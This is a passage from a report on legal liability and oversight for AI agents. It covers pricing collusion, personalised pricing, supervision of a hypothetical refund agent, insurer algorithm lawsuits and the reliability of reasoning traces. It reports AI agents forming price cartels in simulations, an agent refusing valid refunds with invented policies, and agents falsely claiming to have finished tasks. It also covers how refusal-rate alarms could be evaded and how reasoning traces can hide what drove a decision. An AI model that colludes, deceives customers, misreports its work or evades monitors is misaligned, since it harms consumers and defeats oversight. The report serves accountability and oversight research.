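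*‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes something similar in simulated financial markets. Some trading programs gave up on aggressive trades after a bad result, even though those trades could have paid better. Because they all did this, they all made more money. These programs may need better training, while agents that punish price cuts may need to be given less information about their rivals.

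All of this evidence comes from simulations. Keppo and colleagues point out that businesses have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, so there is little public data from real markets.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of its founding treaty covers agreements between businesses and also "concerted practices", in which businesses knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. Neither rule prohibits high prices in themselves. A shop may see its rival's prices and decide not to undercut them, because no court could sensibly order it to ignore them.

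This rule causes little harm if sellers find it hard to keep prices high without talking to one another, as lawmakers have generally assumed. Pricing agents weaken that assumption. The table shows who is likely to be liable in three situations.

| How prices rise | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write to each other and agree | The businesses, if their staff knew; unsettled if nobody did | The businesses, probably even if no manager knew |
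| Rivals share one pricing program | The businesses and the supplier, if they agreed to coordinate through it | The businesses and the supplier, if they knowingly coordinated through it |
| Agents reach high prices independently | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

### Agents that agree with each other

Agents that can send messages sometimes agree on prices openly, as they did in the vending simulations. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another simulation, in which three sellers proposed and accepted a price of 15 in their first messages. If sales managers had written those messages, their employers would have broken the law in the US and the EU.

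If a manager told the agent to make the deal, or found out and let it continue, the business has little defence. Daniel Glad, who leads the US Justice Department's criminal enforcement of competition law, gave the department's view in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He said intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, not on who wrote the code. He also warned that the department prosecutes individuals as well as companies.

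Liability is less clear if nobody knew the agents were coordinating prices. US law requires a "meeting of the minds", and software has no mind in the legal sense. But most US states accept that two programs can form a binding contract of sale even if no human reviews it. A retailer that relies on such contracts when its agent buys kettles could not easily deny that the same agent can agree on their price. That argument is stronger in a customer's claim for compensation than in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would also have to prove somebody's intent.

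The EU is likely to be stricter. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the business that uses it, much like an employee. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a business can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the business could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A business that ignored published tests in which its agent formed cartels would have trouble avoiding liability under that standard.

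Courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, admitted in a plea deal that he had agreed on prices with competitors and used an algorithm to carry out the agreement. His was an easy case because humans made the agreement before the software did anything.

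### Rivals that share one pricing program

Competitors can coordinate through a supplier without contacting each other. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its contract with each business as a spoke. Ordinary supply contracts also form a hub and spokes, but an agreement among the competitors themselves would add a rim. If there is such an agreement, US courts can treat the arrangement as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. Otherwise, they weigh its harms against its benefits.

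American courts have reached different results. In December 2024, a judge in Seattle let tenants pursue a price-fixing claim over software from Yardi, a property technology company. Other judges dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the customers had not plausibly alleged an agreement among the hotels.

The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued in 2024, claiming that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which its software used to align their rents. The department filed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presents the settlement as a way to stop the software from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents. According to Glad, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller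 than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against the landlords.

The government's settlement with RealPage does not ban pricing software, and it pays tenants nothing. On 1 May 2026 the government was still defending it in court against criticism that it was too weak (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). A judge approved the government's separate settlement with Greystar, a landlord, in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). Another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million in June (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In a private class action, landlords had agreed by late 2025 to pay tenants more than $141 million.

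A language model could also be a hub. Glad imagines two competitors that feed confidential information into the same model and follow its recommendations. If each knows that its data will affect the other's prices, he thinks this could amount to an agreement. He adds that many AI providers train on what users type unless the users opt out.

Suppose the retailer and a rival both buy a pricing agent from the same agent builder. If the builder keeps their data separate, each has an ordinary contract with the builder. But if the agent uses the retailer's planned discounts to advise the rival, and both businesses know this and accept it, the retailer, the rival and the builder could all be liable. The model's developer would not become part of their agreement by supplying the same model to both businesses, unless it knowingly helped them coordinate.

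The EU's highest court has ruled on similar arrangements. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent agencies a message about limiting discounts to 3%. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the court upheld a fine on a consultancy that had helped run a cartel but did not sell the products concerned. By the same reasoning, an agent builder could be liable for helping its customers to coordinate.

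### What California's AB 325 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 325 has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The data does not have to be confidential, so an agent that reads rivals' public prices could qualify. Because the law covers distribution as well as use, it applies to agent builders too.

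It also prohibits forcing another business to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. An agent builder that threatened to cut off shops for ignoring its recommendations could break this rule even if the shops had no agreement with each other.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. Claimants under California's competition law need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out at the start that the businesses acted independently. That helps customers who can see prices moving together but not the contracts behind them. To win, claimants still have to prove an agreement or coercion, so AB 325 does not make businesses liable for what their agents learn independently.

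### Agents that never communicate

If the retailer's agent and its rivals' agents only watch each other's prices and stop cutting their own, customers usually have no legal remedy under current law. The US Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. EU law likewise allows businesses to adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct.

The FTC can act against some unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but it has struggled to use this power against companies that charge similar prices. In 1984 an appeals court overturned an FTC order against makers of petrol additives because they had adopted their pricing practices independently and for legitimate reasons.

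In fraud cases, a manager's knowledge can turn an agent's false statements into a crime, but knowledge has much less effect on liability when an agent raises prices. A manager could read Fish and colleagues' paper, copy the instruction that led to the highest prices, and watch the retailer's profits rise without having agreed to anything with a competitor. Telling competitors about her plan would be riskier. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to publish details of their pricing algorithms, because a regulator might treat publication as a message to rivals.

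Riemer and colleagues want to close this gap by assuming that a business using a reasoning agent to set prices intends to collude, unless tests show that the agent competes. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion among humans only because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI removes those obstacles. The argument is strongest for markets with two or three sellers that use similar agents. It is weaker for those with five sellers, where Keppo and colleagues found that prices stayed close to the competitive level. A business whose agent reliably obeys an instruction to compete should also not be liable for how a weaker model behaves.

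The paper's warning against relying on reasoning traces is better supported. In one experiment, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it compete or collude. Its collusion score ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but a second AI that read the traces put the probability of collusion between 32% and 34% throughout. An investigator who searches the traces for an admission of collusion could therefore clear an agent that is keeping prices high.

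### Prices set for each customer

An agent can also raise the price for one customer, without help from rivals, by estimating how much she is willing to pay. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that pricing tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the goods she left in her online basket. In one of their examples, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers first.

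Personalised prices can help some customers and hurt others. Suppose one customer would pay up to $50 for a kettle that costs the shop $30, and another would pay up to $35. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it does best at $50, where it makes $20 from one sale. At $35 it would make only $10 from two. With personal prices, it can also sell to the second customer at $35, and the first pays no more than before. But if five customers would pay up to $35, the best single price is $35, which makes the shop $30 from six sales. Personal prices would then cost the first customer an extra $15 and help nobody except the shop.

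There is more evidence that businesses could do this than that they do. In 2025 Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, checked prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart and found that nearly 75% of items were offered at more than one price. Instacart announced that December that it would end its price tests, Rogelberg reports. The company said it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data. The findings show that customers paid different prices for the same goods, but not that an agent had worked out who would pay more. Delta Air Lines uses AI to help set some domestic fares, but it has also denied basing individual fares on personal data.

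A US business may generally charge whatever customers will accept, and may charge different customers different prices. Even a monopolist may usually set a high price if it gained its position lawfully. EU law prohibits a dominant business from charging unfair prices, but authorities rarely bring such cases. US states limit price rises in emergencies, and a shop may not charge someone more because of her race. If an agent sets prices using a postcode that closely tracks race, intentional discrimination is again hard to prove because no person chose the method.

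US rules on personalised pricing mostly concern disclosure. In New York, a business that uses personal data to set an individual price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The duty falls on the business that offers the price, even if an agent builder supplied the software. In April 2026, Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) counted more than 60 pending state bills that would ban personalised pricing or require disclosure. That month, FTC chairman Ferguson told senators that the agency was working on a possible policy statement about when disclosure becomes an issue under the law against unfair and deceptive practices. EU law already requires online sellers to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price.

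New York does not require businesses to disclose in the notice which data they used, or whether the customer is paying more than others. A shopper who sees the notice beside a $50 kettle can look for a better price elsewhere, but she can't tell whether the person before her paid $35.

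## Can a human supervisor prevent the harm?

A human supervisor can prevent most of the harm if she watches the pattern of an agent's decisions and can stop the agent when the pattern looks wrong. Approving decisions one at a time is much less effective, because a refusal based on a made-up policy looks like any other refusal, and people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Patients are suing two American health insurers, alleging that software refused them coverage when doctors should have made the decision.

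### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can oversee an AI system effectively only if they understand what it is doing, have the power to change the outcome, can control their own behaviour and want to do the job properly. An employer has a lot of influence over all four conditions.

At the invented retailer, the supervisor needs to see the customer's original message, the order and the returns policy. The agent's summary is not enough, because an agent that makes up a policy for the customer may cite the same policy to the supervisor. She needs time to read these documents and enough training to know customers' legal rights. She also needs the authority to switch the agent off, because if she can only correct claims one at a time, the agent will continue to refuse many other customers.

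Even then, she may do nothing if stepping in would count against her. Suppose the retailer judges her department by how much it spends on refunds. She then has the same incentive as the agent to refuse them. Every refusal she overturns makes her results worse, and switching the agent off for a week would make them much worse.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct, but for only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy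 of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%.

People can become worse at supervising an AI when it is more accurate. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job applicants with help from an AI. Recruiters with the more accurate AI made less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one. The hypothetical refund agent handles four out of five valid claims correctly, which may be enough to make a supervisor less careful.

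In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission tested whether supervisors would correct an unfair AI. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

None of these experiments involved refunds. A false policy should be easier to spot than a tumour, because the supervisor can check the rulebook. But she has to think to check it, and she has little reason to when the agent cites a policy by name.

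### Ninety days at the refund desk

The retailer receives 100,000 valid requests in a 90-day quarter, or about 1,100 a day. If staff spend five minutes on each, a day's requests take about 92 hours, a full day's work for about 12 people.

Suppose one supervisor instead reads 50 requests a day, chosen at random, which takes her just over four hours. The agent has wrongly refused 20% of them, but its explanations are plausible and she recognises only one wrongful refusal in 20. She therefore has a 1% chance (0.20 × 0.05) of catching a wrongful refusal each time she reads a request, and about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of catching at least one that day.

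Over a week, her chance of finding at least one bad refusal rises to 97%. But she will find them one at a time, about every two days, and will probably correct each as an ordinary mistake. By the end of the quarter she will have caught about 45 of the 20,000 and recovered about $1,800 of the $800,000 for customers.

| Daily check | Staff time | Chance of noticing a problem that day |
|---|---|---|
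| Read 50 requests, recognise one wrongful refusal in 20 | 4 hours | 40% |
| Read 100 requests, recognise one in 20 | 8 hours | 63% |
| Read 50 requests, recognise half | 4 hours | Over 99% |
| Automatic alarm if refusals exceed 5% | A few minutes | Nearly 100% |

Reading each request more carefully helps more than reading a larger number. If 12 people read every request but recognised only one wrongful refusal in 20, they would catch 1,000 in the quarter, no more than the number of customers who contest a refusal themselves. If the supervisor looked up every policy the agent cited, she would find about ten citations of the same non-existent policy in her first day's sample, which would be hard to dismiss as unrelated mistakes.

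The alarm in the last row does not require anyone to read a claim. Suppose staff refused 2% of these requests, or about 22 a day, before the retailer bought the agent. Random variation would hardly ever take that number above 40, and the agent refuses about 222. An alarm set at 5%, or 56 refusals, would go off on the first day, and the retailer could still pay those customers the next morning. Somebody would have to find out why the rate had risen, since a database error or a wave of suspected fraud could also set off the alarm.

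An agent that kept its refusals just below 5% could still refuse nearly $200,000 of valid claims each quarter without triggering a rate check. The retailer should also carefully review a small sample of claims and track the outcomes of contested refusals. If customers who complain nearly always turn out to be right, somebody should check the claims of those who gave up.

### Does review remove the savings?

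Eugene Soltes, who led the Harvard study of vending machine agents, told the Harvard Gazette that the most straightforward answer may be to hold an agent's managers responsible for what it does, on the assumption that they will supervise it. But he pointed out that many of the promised savings disappear if a human has to take part in every decision.

He is right about full review. At five minutes per request and $25 an hour, reading all 100,000 requests would cost about $208,000 a quarter. If staff could decide a claim without the agent in the same five minutes, the retailer would save nothing on labour by using it.

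However, customers lose money only when the agent refuses them. Reviewing just the 20,000 refusals would cost about $42,000, and if the refusal rate then fell to 2%, the cost would fall to about $4,000. Soltes's objection is much weaker against this kind of review. If the agent stops saving money once somebody checks its refusals, those savings were coming from customers.

The objection is stronger when an agent can do serious, irreversible damage, as Alice's agent did when it exposed other people's files. A supervisor has to approve such actions in advance, even if approval is slow. Reviewing single decisions is a poor way to supervise a pricing agent, because each price may look reasonable by itself. A supervisor would learn more from watching how the agent's prices and profit margins change over several months.

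### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were refusing claims without opening patients' files. For each test or treatment, a program called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay. If it wasn't, the program marked the claim for refusal, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches.

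According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

People wrote the PxDx list, so PxDx was not an AI agent that found its own way to save money. In 2014, for example, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. The company expected 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal, the same share as in the invented case. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payments, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

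Patients sued Cigna in California because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

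At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' account was true, so the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation. He made one finding from evidence, in Cigna's favour, that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients, so those three could not sue over its use.

On 30 October 2026 the patients asked to bring the case on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Lawyers for the two sides proposed that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027 (Morbey and Nicholson, *Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

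### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a prediction program built by the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, explains that the program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

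Lokken's estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed its refusals, and that about 90% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from this allegation. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure does not show that 90% of all refusals were wrong.

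The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If this is accurate, employees who disagreed with the prediction had a strong personal reason to follow it anyway.

UnitedHealth says the algorithm does not make coverage decisions or dictate how long patients can stay in care, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits it did not cover the care Lokken received after the refusal but denies any liability.

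The US health department's inspector general found a worrying pattern at naviHealth, but not its cause. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

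Across all 19 insurers in the report, patients appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals. So at least 17% of all refusals were wrong by the insurers' own later judgement, and nobody knows how many of the patients who didn't appeal would have won.

These findings do not show that nH Predict caused the refusals. They concern admission, while Lokken's case is about how long the insurer kept paying. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that naviHealth refused an even higher share of requests for long-term hospitals (73%) and rehabilitation hospitals (68%). UnitedHealth has given the court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Something other than the algorithm, such as the company's policies or its targets for staff, must explain those refusals.

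In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the patients' claims, including negligence and bad faith, because federal Medicare law already regulates the same subject. He let them continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions (Bloomberg Government, *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules*, 2025).

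In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected, how it evaluated the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to hand over the source code. The order does not settle whether nH Predict made any coverage decisions.

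In the latest ruling available, *Minute Entry* (1 September 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told both sides to propose new deadlines. The earlier timetable, in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and had the case ready for trial in December 2027.

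Both lawsuits depend on a promise that qualified people would make the decisions. The same argument would not apply to a retailer that never made such a promise, but a retailer that writes "our team has reviewed your request" under every automatic refusal might face a similar claim.

### Who takes the blame when review fails

A business that pretends to have human review may also put its own staff at risk. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

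One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over in a confusing emergency. Much of the public discussion was still about their errors.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators faulted her for watching her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

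The retailer's records might show the supervisor's name on 20,000 approvals but not that of the manager who set the profit goal and gave her ten seconds for each claim. The manager, unlike the supervisor, could have reduced the workload or changed the goal. The supervisor is still to blame if she noticed the false policy and kept approving refusals. But if she never had a realistic chance to notice it, her signature is very weak evidence that she is responsible.

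### Rules that require a human

Lawmakers often respond to such failures by requiring a human to make the final decision. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that most people cannot do what these policies require. The policies can also do harm, because they make a faulty system seem safe enough to use and shift responsibility to front-line staff.

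A US Medicare pilot described in Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* uses AI to help assess requests for certain treatments, but a licensed clinician must make every decision not to pay. Under this rule, a patient would know that a clinician refused her request, but not whether the clinician spent ten minutes or 1.2 seconds reviewing it. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of how the pilot works in practice.

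Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its form of oversight works. The public would then decide whether to approve the proposal. A retailer could run a similar experiment by adding 100 invented requests, each with a wrongful refusal, to the supervisor's queue. If she recognised only five, the retailer would know that its review was failing before customers lost money.

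In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a standard for human control that doesn't require a person to approve each decision. First, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

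The invented agent fails the first condition because it refuses to pay a customer even though she is owed the money, which is a good reason to pay her. It fails the second if nobody at the retailer knows that agents with profit goals may cheat customers. Adding a supervisor who clicks "approve" would not change either result. An agent that reliably pays valid claims, run by a manager who has tested it and is responsible for it, could meet both conditions even if no person read most of its decisions.

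The standard is harder to enforce than a rule about signatures because people at the same business may have conflicting reasons, and a regulator cannot easily measure whether a system responds to the right ones. The standard is more useful for deciding what to test than whom to fine.

### Europe's oversight duties do not reach the refund desk

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk, requires more than a signature. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough.

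Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. The article does not explicitly protect an overseer whose employer penalises her for using that authority.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list includes AI used in hiring, in checking people's creditworthiness, and in assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. It does not include ordinary refunds or shop prices, so the oversight duties would not cover the retailer's agent, even if it refused every claim.

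They do not yet apply to listed systems either. The EU has postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

EU data protection law may help some customers sooner. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and when it allows them, it often gives that person a right to have a human step in. It is unclear whether refusing a $40 refund is significant enough. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A business therefore might not escape the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends.

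Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by IMDA in January 2026, advises businesses to limit what an agent can do, require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and check over time that this oversight still works. It also recommends monitoring agents after deployment. Monitoring matters more for refunds, because no single $40 refusal would seem important enough to need approval. Retailers are not legally required to follow the framework.

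### Directors and senior managers

Company law gives directors a duty to monitor that does not depend on the AI Act's list. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where *Caremark* (1996) is the leading case. Directors of these companies must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious problems, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders seldom win these cases because they must prove more than carelessness.

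In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility.

A retailer's board that never asked how its agent treated customers would be in a weaker position than one that received monthly refund refusal rates and misread them. But a court might not consider refunds as central to a shop as safe food is to an ice cream maker. A claim against the directors would also belong to the company, so cheated customers would not receive the money. In Cohen Milstein's *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), for example, two investors are suing current and former UnitedHealth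 directors and officers on the company's behalf for alleged breaches of duty.

UK financial regulation is closer to Soltes's idea of making managers answer for the software they oversee. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms must record what each senior manager is responsible for. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise her personally if they show she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. She remains responsible for work she delegates to software.

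In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts properly. The regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to check the main supplier's assurances that it was ready. A refund manager at an ordinary retailer who trusted an agent builder's assurances in the same way could not be fined under this regime, because it covers only financial firms.

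## How can customers prove what an agent did?

A customer can usually prove that a business refused her refund, but she needs the business's own records to prove that its agent cheated people systematically. In the case of the invented retailer, one refusal looks like an ordinary dispute about a kettle because the other 19,999 refusals appear only in the retailer's files. Courts can order a business to hand over such files, but some of the rules that would help most do not cover people who have lost only money.

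### What a claimant has to show

The customer may need only a receipt and a photograph of the crack to recover her own $40. She can show that the agent misstated the policy by comparing its email with the retailer's website. She needs more evidence to show that the retailer misled many customers, that the developer is partly at fault, or that a manager knew.

Some of that evidence is in the agent's tool calls (its requests to other software).

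| What a claimant has to show | Records that would show it | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Messages to the customer, tool calls | Customer (messages only), retailer |
| Its cause | Instructions, model version, tool calls, reasoning traces | Retailer, agent builder, developer |
| The pattern | Outcomes of all similar claims | Retailer |
| The loss | Orders and payments | Customer, retailer |

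Suppose the retailer blames a wrong deadline in its database, but the log shows that the agent refused claims without ever opening the returns policy. The retailer's explanation fails unless the agent's instructions contained the same error. An expert who has those instructions and knows the model version can also rerun old claims under a different goal, unless the developer has withdrawn that version.

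Customers can't always rely on an agent's own account of its work. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents with email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several cases agents said they had completed tasks when they had not. One agent agreed to delete an email containing a secret, although it had no tool for deleting emails. It reset its email program instead, announced that the reset was complete, and lost access to its mail without properly checking that the secret was gone.

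Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not estimate how common they are. Still, a refund agent could record a payment that never left the retailer's bank, so a claimant should ask for the payment records as well as the agent's notes. The agents in the study could also edit their own instructions and memory files. If a refund agent can do that, its current instructions may not be the ones it had when it refused a claim. Other software should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't change it.

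### Can a court trust a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace may leave out whatever led an agent to refuse a claim, even though it seems to be the most direct evidence of the reason. The trace is text that the model produces, not a recording of the calculations inside it.

To test whether a model's reasoning trace leaves out something that affected its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The trace fails the test if the model switches to that answer and the trace never mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

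Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and in 69.7% of these the trace included an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the type of hint.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
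| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, probably in part because the hints were more explicit than Chen's, and another way of judging the traces raised the overall rate to 82.6%. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. This gap matters more to a claimant than the overall rates, because a customer who sees only the agent's email may be missing an explanation that is in the trace.

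Loan decisions resemble refund decisions more closely than exam questions do. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on applications for jobs, loans and university places, in pairs designed to differ in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When the applicant's religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited it. In one pair, the model treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other. A refund agent that refuses customers who seem unlikely to complain could likewise give a plausible reason every time.

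*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that a reasoning trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, and reasoning traces helped too. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

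A court should give more weight to what an agent's trace contains than to what it lacks. If the trace contains a plan to refuse small claims because few customers will dispute a refusal, and the agent's refusals fit that plan, the trace is good evidence against the retailer. A trace that mentions only the returns policy is much weaker evidence in the retailer's favor.

Even a trace that accurately records the agent's reasoning may not help to divide the fault between the retailer and the developer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that no existing experiment can show that a deceptive goal is the model's own, because its training and its inputs could explain the same behaviour. A court can't hold the model liable, so it can leave that question open, but it must separate the effects of the developer's training from those of the retailer's instructions. Rerunning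 the agent with a different goal does this better than reading its trace.

Traces may also be getting less informative. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Developers also have reasons to withhold raw traces, since competitors could train their own models on them and the traces may contain dangerous information. A retailer may therefore have only a summary of the trace, and its customers would have to get the original from the developer. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to raw traces, and a court-appointed expert could be one of them.

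### Court orders and presumptions

In US lawsuits, each side can use a process called discovery to demand relevant documents from the other, if the burden is proportionate to the case. People who have lost only money can use it too. The patients suing UnitedHealth used it to get an order for documents about how nH Predict works. But claimants usually have to describe a plausible wrong before discovery starts, which is difficult if the evidence is in the defendant's files. A judge is also unlikely to order a search of 100,000 claims over one $40 refund, so discovery is most useful when many customers sue together. Regulators can demand records without waiting for a customer to sue.

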